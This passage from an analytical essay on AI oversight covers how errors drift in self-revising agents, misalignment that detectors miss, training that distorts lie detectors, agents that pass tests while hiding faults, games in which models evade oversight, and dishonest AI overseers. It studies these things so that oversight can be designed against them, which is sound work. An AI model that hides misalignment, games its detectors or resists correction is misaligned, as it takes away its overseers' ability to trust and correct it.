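With *a* = 0.9, this is about 5.3 times *s*², so the typical distance is 2.3 steps. The typical distance never reaches zero because each revision adds new error while shrinking the old.

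The next table gives the mean-square distance in units of *s*², first with no outside checks and then with a perfect check after one revision in ten, chosen at random:

| Growth factor | No checks | Checking one revision in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.6 |
| 1 | Grows without limit | 9 |

An agent that strongly corrects itself gains little from these checks. When *a* is 0.99, the agent still corrects itself, but most of the correction comes from the checks. A designer who believes only that *a* is below 1 therefore doesn't yet know whether it is safe to check less often.

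A basin also has an edge, beyond which the growth factor may exceed 1. With *a* = 0.9 and normally distributed steps, an agent is more than five steps from the reference about 3% of the time, but more than ten steps away only about once in 76,000 revisions. Most agents would therefore leave a basin fairly soon if its edge were at five steps, but would stay for a very long time if it were at ten.

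A wide basin helps less against rare, large faults. In the earlier example of a 1% chance per revision of jumping ten units, a growth factor of 0.9 would still keep the mean-square distance at 5.3, but the first jump would carry the agent out of a basin five units wide. Christiano made the same exception when he said that agents stay in the ravine only if they don't jump to a completely different part of the landscape.

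### When testing runs out of faults to find

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that the basin is an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, work out what went wrong and fix it. A corrigible agent lets them keep doing this. But the process depends on visible faults, and Gillen expects it to "run out of fuel" once tests stop finding any. The remaining faults are those that appear only in new conditions.

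Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship. The builder can test the ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks, drag and poor handling under load. To prepare for the storm, the builder has to estimate the greatest stress waves can cause, test individual parts against it, and allow for salt, sea life and human error. This works because the builder has a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Someone who made blind changes until the lake tests went well would have no good reason to trust the ship in a storm.

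An AI agent working in a laboratory might start to behave differently once it has run ten large research projects, improved itself with the engineers' approval and thought deeply about why it does what it does. Gillen illustrates how this could happen with examples from human psychology. People can have a desire that they don't notice until it becomes achievable, or follow habits that please their parents until they examine those habits. Someone who behaves well by imagining a mentor's reaction may stop doing so once they think they know more than the mentor.

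An agent with flaws like these could pass every earlier test. It couldn't warn its developers, because it too would be guessing about future conditions. With machine learning, developers can also train away a bad behaviour without knowing whether they have removed its cause or only taught the agent to pass the test.

In the model's terms, developers measure the growth factor under test conditions, and it may differ elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when they changed the permission rules in their experiments.

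Gillen considers several replies. He agrees that each fault developers fix improves the odds, but thinks the benefit soon levels off, leaving developers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers could introduce the agent to the new conditions slowly, testing and retraining it along the way. He answers that a capable agent may recognise the tests, and that retraining may remove the evidence of a fault without removing the fault. Developers could also read the agent's written reasoning, but some flaws wouldn't appear there until something triggered them, and a capable agent might foresee the consequences of writing a thought down.

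A reader asked why the agent couldn't notice a problem as it emerges and report it while still willing to help. Gillen accepted that this could happen, for instance if the agent gradually came to know more than its overseer, but he expected most such changes to be sudden. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religious faith in stages, which gives a pastor time to step in.

This disagreement is about how many revisions a change takes. Suppose an overseer checks one revision in ten and repairs 80% of the faults present at a check. If the agent remains correctable for only one revision after a fault emerges, the overseer has an 8% chance of repairing it in time. If the agent remains correctable for ten revisions, the chance is 57%, and for 50 revisions it is over 98%. Developers could try to measure how long agents remain correctable by giving them mild faults and recording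 how long they continue to report them.

Gillen concludes that building highly capable AI this way is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by imagining design flaws that tests would miss and judging how plausible each one was. He acknowledges that he could have overestimated the risk by inventing implausible flaws, or underestimated it by failing to think of real ones. His argument shows that passing tests can't establish a growth factor below 1 in conditions the tests don't cover, but it doesn't show how many hidden flaws there are.

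The argument also depends on the first failure in new conditions being hidden or irreversible. Another reader noted that a shipbuilder can test a ship at sea for half an hour on a calm day, then come back to study the results. Gillen replied that AI researchers don't yet have the theory needed to learn about dangerous settings from safe tests. He would be more optimistic about an architecture that let developers inspect an agent's beliefs and desires directly.

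### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Faults might also build up when conditions stay the same. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment throughout, when their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable.

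In one hypothetical example, agents have long-term memory that changes their values as they work. Their developers use lie detectors and correct the agents that the detectors flag. Corrected agents eventually drift again, but agents whose misalignment the detectors miss stay as they are, so undetected misalignment becomes more common.

The basic intuition is that alignment is a very particular arrangement of a model's parameters, and random changes tend to disturb particular arrangements, just as heat spreads out from a warm pot. Clymer and colleagues point out a weakness in this. Misalignment that escapes detection is a particular arrangement too, so random changes should disturb it as well. For drift to run mainly from alignment to hidden misalignment, they argue, three things would have to be true:

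- Among models that perform equally well in training, many more arrangements of the parameters produce hidden misalignment than alignment.
- Training can move a model from one kind of arrangement to the other without passing through a stage of worse performance.
- After long enough training, models tend to end up in the larger region, wherever they started.

They know of no direct test of these claims, and the related evidence is mixed. They cite Qi and colleagues, who found that further training on harmless data removed a model's safety training, and Cundy and colleagues, who found that training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. But developers did not train DeepSeek-R1-Zero to be harmless or honest, and its written reasoning still appears mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they have seen resembles characters from a model's training text or behaviour that training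 had directly rewarded, not goals a model came across by accident.

In a small experiment, Clymer and colleagues also trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instructions and answers that neither rewarded nor discouraged alignment. They then tested it on scenarios in which obeying the law conflicted with preserving itself. In one, a model could give accurate technical advice about a law requiring off switches for AI, or exaggerate the difficulties to protect its own freedom. Llama hardly changed. When they trained GPT-4o-mini, its misalignment rose and then fell again, which the hypothesis doesn't predict and they couldn't explain. Even a steady rise would have supported only part of the hypothesis, because the experiment never selected for alignment.

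Overall, they guess that the hypothesis will "either end up being inaccurate, or unproblematic", because there may not be many more ways to be covertly misaligned than aligned, or drift may be too slow to matter. They still take it seriously as a possibility for more capable systems, which may hide misalignment better and go through more revisions.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives a more worrying account of the near future. It argues that an AI with largely benign motivations could develop dangerous ones while in use, and that this is the most plausible near-term route to consistently adversarial AI. If so, an assessment made before release would miss the main risk.

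### How selection can favour hidden faults

If a fixed detector always misses one kind of fault, faults of that kind will accumulate, as in the earlier example of an overseer who repaired four of the five kinds of fault. Developers can make this much worse, depending on what they do with the agents they catch.

Suppose that 1% of aligned agents develop a fault at each revision. A detector always catches nine-tenths of these faults and never catches the rest. Developers could replace each faulty agent they catch with a trusted original. They could also replace it with a copy of a randomly chosen agent that passed, as they would if they were breeding from the survivors. The share of agents with a hidden fault is then:

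| Revisions | Replacing with trusted originals | Replacing with copies of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 200 | 18% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 94% |

With copies of survivors, the odds that an agent has a hidden fault are

*u* · ((1 − *p*)^(−*t*) − 1),

where *p* is the fault rate and *u* is the share of faults that the detector misses. After the first few hundred revisions, these odds grow by about 1% per revision. Hidden faults don't spread from one agent to another in this example. They become more common because aligned agents keep developing faults, while agents with hidden faults never leave the population and supply some of the copies.

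Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents in which developers always put in an aligned replacement, whose other traits come from the current population. Each agent has its own chance of drifting at each step, and its misalignment is either always or never detectable. The aligned share fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

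The decline slows because agents that drift quickly soon leave the aligned group. After 100 steps, most agents still aligned are ones that take more than 100 steps to drift. The chance of drifting at step *t* is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*t*, and adding up these chances gives a logarithm. But when the starting population contained few slow-drifting agents, much more hidden misalignment built up before the decline slowed, so selecting for stability helps only if developers can find stable agents early.

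Training can also damage the detector. In the paper's second model, training adjusts four numbers: the system's capability, its alignment, and the detector's bias and noisiness. The detector's reading is the system's alignment plus the bias, with random noise, capped at 100%. Training rewards capability and a high reading, and occasionally lowers alignment slightly.

Alignment and bias contribute to the detector's reading in the same way, so a training step that raises the reading raises both equally. If there is no noise and a nudge lowers alignment from 100% to 99%, training restores the reading by adding half a percentage point to alignment and half to the bias. After 100 such nudges, alignment is down to 50%, but the detector still reads 100%. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery surface, where each blow drives the nail in but also pushes the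 box away.

Noise increases the bias even without any nudges, because the cap lets noise lower the reading of a perfectly aligned system but not raise it. Training can reduce the resulting false alarms by making the detector exaggerate.

When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero, and a large enough penalty kept the system aligned. Such a penalty might arise naturally if the detector relied on internal representations that the model also needed for its work. A model that distorted them to escape detection would then get worse at, say, programming.

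Other remedies follow from the same models. If every kind of fault has some chance of being caught and repaired at each check, the misaligned share stays bounded, so it helps to add tests that use different evidence. Developers can restore trusted originals instead of copying whichever agents passed. They can also keep at least one test out of training and selection, so that no training step directly rewards a better score on it. If agents keep improving on the other tests but do worse on this one, developers have reason to suspect that the other tests no longer measure alignment.

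### What a theorem about corrigibility can guarantee

A designer might prefer to build corrigibility into the agent's goals rather than hope it sustains itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the usual single reward with five separate scores. In order of priority, they cover deferring to a person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In each round, the agent can act without permission, wait for approval or shut itself down.

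The agent adds up the scores, but their weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh safety. For example, if the task score runs from −1 to 1 and any irreversible effect gets the full penalty, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval instead of acting raises the deference score from −1 to 1, which adds 14 points. At worst, waiting loses 8 points on truthfulness, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, 13 in total, so the agent always waits.

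Nayebi then extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. The proof assumes that the agent's learned version of the scores is never wrong by more than a fixed amount and that its plans are close to the best available. It also assumes that every agent it creates inherits the original scores and weights. Under these conditions, the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible in *T* rounds is at most

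ε · *C* · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T* − 1)).

Here ε combines the errors in scoring and planning, and *C* depends on the gaps between the weights. The discount factor, γ, is how much the agent values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now.

The chance of failure is zero if the errors are exactly zero, but otherwise the bound soon becomes too loose to use. The proof needs a discount factor below one third, so it covers only agents that care very little about the future. With a discount factor of 0.3, the sum in brackets is about 73,000 for ten rounds and 12 billion for twenty. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a smaller range, but does not work out how this would satisfy the proof's conditions. The theorem doesn't rule out failure when the bound is loose, but it doesn't show that failure is likely either.

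The theorem's other guarantees are weak too. One concerns the gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. As long as the agent avoids the failures above, the chance that this loss ever passes a level λ over *T* rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). For the halfway point and ten rounds, that limit is about 99%. Another guarantee is that people benefit overall, but it applies only if every round brings the greatest possible benefit and there are no errors.

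For a self-revising agent, the inheritance assumption matters most. If every new agent receives the scores and weights intact, the scores and weights can't drift. Changes to the learned scores count as errors, so assuming that these errors stay below a fixed limit means assuming that drift is already under control. The 2025 version of the paper called the framework "implementable", while Nayebi's 2026 workshop version says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

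*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) tries to change nearly any goal so that the agent has no incentive to resist correction. The agent predicts the reward it would receive if it could prevent an update without penalty, and pursues that predicted reward without looking further ahead, so it gains nothing by resisting the update. The paper proves that such goals also discourage the agent from deliberately modifying itself, and reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that were given the goal in a prompt. An agent can still lose a corrigible goal by accident, for example by carelessly tidying its memory.

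Nayebi also considers what an overseer can verify once someone has changed an agent's values, and proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, Nayebi constructs an agent that does nothing while the program runs and violates corrigibility if the program finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether such an agent will violate corrigibility could also determine whether any program will finish, which is known to be impossible.

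This rules out a universal checker but not proofs about particular agents. Developers who allow only certain kinds of revision may be able to verify all of them. Nayebi also shows that an overseer can feasibly check a limited number of steps by running the agent repeatedly and estimating how often it misbehaves. In the proof, an agent counts as safe if the estimate is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. An overseer would need a much stricter limit, which takes many more runs. They would also have to repeat the test after each revision, because the result applies only to the version tested.

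## When overseers tire, fall behind or act against the rest

So far, we have assumed that each overseer's accuracy is fixed. Real reviewers become less accurate when they rarely find problems, and an overseer that could check last year's agent may be unable to check this year's. AI overseers may also be dishonest, so a panel may have to cope with members that try to mislead the rest.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

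People searching for a target among distractors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one case in ten contains one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). That article also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not explain all of those misses. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport security contain a target.

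Habit explains some of the misses, because someone who nearly always answers "nothing there" may start to give that answer too quickly. People also miss targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) found this to be the main reason people missed rare targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

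These experiments used visual searches. People who review an agent's revisions read code, logs and explanations, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them. If the effect carries over to them, developers who make faults rarer will also lower the repair rate, *d*.

The overseer's own records would not reveal the change. In the long run, an overseer repairs faults about as often as new ones arise. With a fault rate of 0.1%, it makes about one repair per 1,000 revisions, whether it notices most faults at the next check or only after many checks. The following figures assume a check after every revision and no harmful corrections:

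| Fault rate | Repair rate | Repairs per 1,000 revisions | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 1 | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1 | 2.0% |

If the repair rate falls to 60%, most of the benefit of rarer faults remains. The last row uses the baggage screeners' miss rate as an extreme case. Faults there occur a tenth as often as in the first row, but the agent spends nearly twice as much time misaligned.

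The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt that tested seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. Going by their titles, two later papers report reducing the effect, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) with probe trials and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) with rewards. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which contain known targets, was no better than having two people screen each case.

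An overseer's manager could plant known faults in copies of the agent's revisions. If one in ten of the cases reviewers see had a planted fault, their work would grow by about 11%. Reviewers may also raise more false alarms, which could increase the harmful correction rate, so this remedy is safer when reviewers respond to an alarm by reloading a trusted version.

### Overseers weaker than the agent

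An attentive overseer can still fail because the agent is more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against each other in four games to measure this. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts a difference in rating into an expected result. A player rated *x* points below its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*x*/400)),

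or about 9% if *x* is 400. Each model had one rating for overseeing and another for evading oversight. Engels and colleagues compared both with its general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a secret opponent | Overseer | 13.5% |
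| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Agent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than no oversight. The Backdoor Code result is slightly less worrying than it looks, because although stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, these were no harder for the overseer to detect than those from weaker models.

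The success rates in the table are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each game. To see why that number varies, suppose that ratings for overseeing and evading both rise point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable agent. A single step across a 400-point gap in ability then succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two equal steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. Without the initial advantage, nesting lowers the chance of success from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

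Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and multiplied the fitted success rates. The steps may depend on one another, which could make the true chance of success higher or lower. The games also used models prompted to deceive, not models with a lasting aim of their own. Newer models may produce different slopes.

Oversight of this kind has to succeed repeatedly. If one failure means permanent loss of control and each round succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of having lost control reaches about 50% after seven rounds.

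The gap between capability and oversight can also grow. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model AI systems that do research on both, with a fixed share of the effort going to oversight. In each field, λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio of oversight to capability eventually shrinks towards zero if λ − β is smaller for oversight than for capability, and grows if it is larger. The share of effort affects the timing but not the outcome, unless λ − β is the same in both fields.

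For capability, the paper uses illustrative values of 1.40 and 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Oversight research with a λ of 1.2 and a β of 1 would then fall behind capability even if it received 90% of the effort. However, this result applies as the model approaches a date when capability becomes infinite. Over any shorter period, a larger share of the effort could still determine whether oversight is adequate. Li and colleagues do not offer the model as a forecast.

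### When an overseer tells different stories

Besides casting a wrong vote, a dishonest overseer can tell one member of a panel that the agent passed a check and another that it failed. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). In the paper, generals around a besieged city must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors.

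An oversight panel can face the same problem. Suppose a lead overseer checks an agent and sends a verdict, "restore" or "continue", to two others, Ben and Chloe. Ben controls the agent's memory and Chloe controls its code, so restoring only one could break the agent by mixing versions. At most one of the three overseers is dishonest, but nobody knows which. The panel therefore needs a rule that makes honest members take the same action and, if the lead is honest, follow the lead's verdict.

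Suppose first that the lead is honest and tells Ben and Chloe to restore, but Chloe falsely tells Ben that she heard "continue". Ben must restore, because the lead is honest.

Now suppose the lead is dishonest and tells Ben to restore and Chloe to continue. Chloe truthfully tells Ben what she heard. Ben has received the same messages as before, so any rule that made him restore in that case will also make him restore in this one. By the same reasoning, Chloe must follow the "continue" she received, whatever Ben tells her. The two honest members therefore take different actions, and no rule can prevent this.

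With a fourth member, the group can agree even if one member lies. The lead sends a verdict to the three others, who tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one of the three lies, each honest member has two true reports and one false one. If the lead lies, the other three are honest and all see the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

In general, a panel needs at least 3*k* + 1 members to tolerate *k* Byzantine faults, which means seven members for two faults and ten for three. If a smaller panel were enough, three people could divide its roles among themselves, with at most *k* roles each, and solve the three-member problem, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also proved that approximate agreement requires just as many members, so a panel of overseers would still need at least 3*k* + 1 even if they only had to settle on similar risk scores.

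If messages carry unforgeable signatures and the lead signs both "restore" and "continue", Ben and Chloe can show each other the signed messages and see that the lead is dishonest. They can then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as restoring whenever verdicts conflict. With signatures, honest members can agree on what one member sent, however many of the others are dishonest. A panel that then votes still needs an honest majority, and Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* gives 2*k* + 1 members as enough. Most oversight panels could use signatures, or a trusted program that shows every member the same record of votes, so they don't need the larger number of members.

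### Restoring overseers on a schedule

A panel that tolerates one faulty member will eventually fail if its members keep going wrong and nobody repairs them. Waiting for signs of trouble before repairing members is risky, because a dishonest member can behave correctly until enough others have joined it.

*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) addresses this problem in a computer service that runs as several copies on different machines. The system restores every copy periodically, even if nothing seems wrong with it. Any number of copies can fail over the system's life, provided that fewer than a third become faulty within one "window of vulnerability". In tests, restoring copies often enough to keep this window between two and ten minutes slowed the service only a little.

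A restoration has to work even if an attacker controls the copy. In Castro and Liskov's design, a timer that a remote attacker cannot alter interrupts the machine and starts a recovery program from read-only memory. A separate chip guards the machine's private key, so the attacker cannot steal it and impersonate the copy later. The copy also obtains fresh keys for its messages, and the other copies reject messages that use old ones. The system staggers the restorations. Most of the copies it restores are healthy, so restoring a copy must not damage it. Likewise, an oversight panel has to keep the harmful correction rate for its overseers close to zero.

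Suppose each of four AI overseers has a 0.1% chance of becoming faulty at each revision of the agent, independently of the others, and the panel can tolerate only one faulty member. Without restoration, the probability that two or more are faulty after 1,000 revisions is 86%. If the designer restores all four after every ten revisions, the chance that two or more become faulty within the same window is about 0.06%, and over the 100 windows the risk adds up to 5.7%. Shortening the windows to five revisions roughly halves that risk. Using seven overseers with ten-revision windows reduces it from 5.7% to about 0.3%.

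These numbers depend heavily on overseers failing independently. If the agent finds a message that corrupts one AI overseer, the same message may work on every copy of that model. Restoring a corrupted copy leaves it as vulnerable as before, so the designer also has to fix the weakness or use overseers that don't share it.

### Applying Byzantine fault tolerance to AI safety

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building AI systems on these principles. At least 3*f* + 1 separate AI modules would receive the same input and propose an action, where *f* is the number of faulty modules to tolerate. The system would act only when enough of them agreed. The modules would run in isolation and preferably use different designs and training data. The paper points to the Space Shuttle, which used four computers running identical software and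 a fifth with independently written software as a backup.

The proposal is useful where a single compromised module could otherwise issue a dangerous command, but tolerating one faulty module takes about four times the computation. The paper describes an architecture and reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often AI modules would fail together.

Its claims about correctness are sometimes too strong. It states that agreement on a correct outcome is assured if a majority of modules are correct, but under its own 3*f* + 1 rule, a panel of five tolerates only one Byzantine module, so three correct modules would not be enough. More importantly, a module can follow the protocol and still be wrong. In Castro and Liskov's service, every healthy copy starts in the same state and performs the same deterministic calculation, so a result from even one healthy copy is right. Two honest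 AI overseers, however, can disagree about whether an agent's plan is acceptable, or agree and both be mistaken.

In one of the paper's examples, four modules in a self-driving car classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while a fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The consensus is to drive on. This prevents needless braking if the fifth module is faulty, but overrules a correct warning if it is the only one that has detected a pedestrian. deVadoss and Artzt discuss this trade-off and suggest different voting thresholds for different actions. For an oversight panel, it would often be safer to let one member pause the agent and to require broad agreement before it resumes.

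Lamport and colleagues acknowledged that although their algorithms ensure that all working processors use the same input, a faulty sensor can supply them all with the same meaningless value. deVadoss and Artzt likewise acknowledge that modules with a shared bias or flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision." A Byzantine protocol can stop a minority of dishonest overseers from dividing or impersonating the others, but showing that the honest ones can recognise misalignment requires separate evidence.

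### When people choose which AI systems to restore

People may also influence alignment without repairing any particular agent, by deciding which AI systems to support. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses this as natural selection among lineages, which are groups of AI systems that share a way of behaving, as members of a model family might. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), systems produce the resources needed to make more copies. An aligned system uses a fraction *c* of those resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed one uses them all for its own growth.

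Alignment is therefore a handicap in normal times. But each generation also has a chance *w* of a shock that hits a whole lineage at once, such as a failure of its shared weights or hardware. People then help to restore the lineage's systems. They restore an aligned system with probability *y*, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *y*. Let *h* be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a multiple of what human help provides.

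Now suppose that a wholly self-directed lineage devotes a small fraction *x* of its activity to aligned work. Its growth in a normal generation falls by a fraction *c* · *x*. After a shock, its average restoration rises from 1 − *y* + *h* by (2*y* − 1) · *x*. Growth compounds over generations, so selection favours the change if the proportional gain, weighted by the chance of a shock, exceeds the proportional loss in normal times:

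*w* · (2*y* − 1) / (1 − *y* + *h*) > (1 − *w*) · *c*.

For a lineage that cannot restore itself, *h* is zero, and solving for *y* gives a minimum accuracy of

(*w* + (1 − *w*) · *c*) / (2*w* + (1 − *w*) · *c*).

With a 1% chance of a shock and a 5% cost of alignment, this is about 86%. Below that accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all, because self-directed systems receive too much of the help without paying for it. Just above it, selection favours only a little:

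| Targeting accuracy | Share of aligned activity favoured if *h* is zero | Value of *h* at which alignment disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.8% | 0.005 |
| 90% | 7.6% | 0.06 |
| 95% | 14.5% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.20 |

The last column shows the autonomy limit. Even if people never make a mistake, selection does not favor alignment in a lineage that can provide itself with a fifth of the restoration that people offer. Lo and Zhao describe two ways to reach the limit. Lineages may invest in repairing themselves, and once this protects them with fewer resources than serving people does, selection abruptly starts to favor self-repair. Or the number of AI systems may grow until a fixed amount of human help provides too little for each to matter.

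Rewards in normal times can do more than restoration alone. If people give a chosen system extra resources worth 10% of its normal output, 75% accuracy is enough to offset the 5% loss, and selection then favours full alignment.

Accurate targeting takes time and money, but its benefits may reach everyone. A company that carefully evaluates AI systems before restoring them bears the whole expense, while its competitors also gain if AI systems become more helpful. Each company then has a reason to leave the evaluation to others. Lo and Zhao model this as competition between people who target accurately and people who choose at random. The careful group always dies out if the benefits are shared equally. It can survive if its members keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if it starts large enough. In the example above, at least 71% of people would have to target perfectly before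 selection favoured any alignment.

Harsher penalties don't necessarily make up for poor evaluation. In another of the paper's examples, evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Being aligned reduces a system's growth by 10%, only appearing aligned reduces it by 15%, and evading human control reduces it by 20%. Genuinely aligned systems do best only when the penalty for being judged self-directed is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Below that range, self-directed systems do best. Above it, systems that only appear aligned do best, because genuinely aligned ones lose too much when evaluators misjudge them.

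A designer can't use the 86% figure as a target for an overseer's repair rate. In the models of a single agent, a check returns a misaligned agent to the reference, and with one-way faults even a low repair rate reduces the misaligned share. In Lo and Zhao's model, people change which lineages become common rather than correcting a system's behaviour, and helping the wrong lineage directly strengthens a competitor of the right one. The thresholds also depend on the risk of shocks and on how well lineages can restore themselves, which Lo and Zhao say are both hard to estimate. Their human population changes by inheritance, whereas real institutions can change their policies within months.

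Selection is also much slower than repair. In simulations that began just after human control ended, AI populations typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to approach the level of alignment that selection favoured. During the first 50 generations, they looked far more aligned than they would eventually become.

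## Testing whether an oversight plan is sufficient

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles customer refunds. The agent revises its notes and instructions 200 times a week, and the company counts it as misaligned whenever it would break the written refund policy. The company needs to know how many of those revisions its staff should check.

A business testing an oversight plan should fix the rules of the test before it collects any data. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether a business can deploy an agent with a given amount of human review. The business chooses a target success rate, uses one set of cases to find the cheapest arrangement that meets it, and then tests that arrangement, unchanged, on new cases. The arrangement passes only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate reaches the target, which is stricter than requiring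 the measured rate to reach it. If it fails, the business can't adjust it and retry on the same cases, since some version would eventually pass by luck.

### Choosing the target

The company decides to tolerate an agent that is misaligned 2% of the time, or for about four of the 200 revisions each week. An average like this is a sensible target only in what Christiano calls a "low-stakes" setting, where a handful of decisions never matters much and overseers can correct the agent long before its mistakes add up to serious harm.

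Refunds meet this condition if each payment is small. If the agent could also erase customers' records, the company would need a separate limit on the probability that it does so. Chatrath and colleagues allow for such a limit on the probability of a specified severe failure, in addition to the success rate.

### Estimating the fault rate

Experienced staff first examine every revision for a trial period, more thoroughly than routine checks would. Suppose they examine 3,000 revisions over 15 weeks and find no faults. If the fault rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none in 3,000 independent revisions would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. With no faults in *n* revisions, this limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 revisions without a fault, or nearly three years.

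A single fault among the 3,000 would raise the limit to 0.16%. The 0.1% limit holds only if the examiners notice every fault. If they notice only half, it doubles to 0.2%. Running ten copies of the agent at once would speed up the trial, but ten copies doing the same work don't provide ten times the evidence.

### Planting faults

At a fault rate of 0.1%, the agent develops about ten faults a year, which is too few to measure the repair rate. The company can plant faults in copies of the agent's revisions and mix these copies with sound revisions. It then counts how many planted faults the overseers repair and how many sound revisions they damage.

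Anthropic commissioned a large test of this kind for Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user to approve each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also using the results to justify making the classifier the default.

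A test's result can depend heavily on which faults the tester plants. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, had 36 participants oversee a coding agent. When the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. Those extremes are imprecise because there were only about a dozen attempts at each defect, but a tester who planted only the easiest one would have got a misleadingly high repair rate.

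Testing also affects the people tested. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first solutions. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The effect of a reminder that the agent can fail may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between.

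Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because people can only plant faults they have thought of, and real faults are often ones nobody anticipated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment by Kraishan in which AI agents flagged an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The company should base its planted faults on real incidents where it can, and report the repair rate for each kind of fault.

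The test should also include faults that were not used to improve the oversight. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against one set of synthetic attacks, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested it on another set Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks in that set that the earlier version had missed, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to the known examples. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

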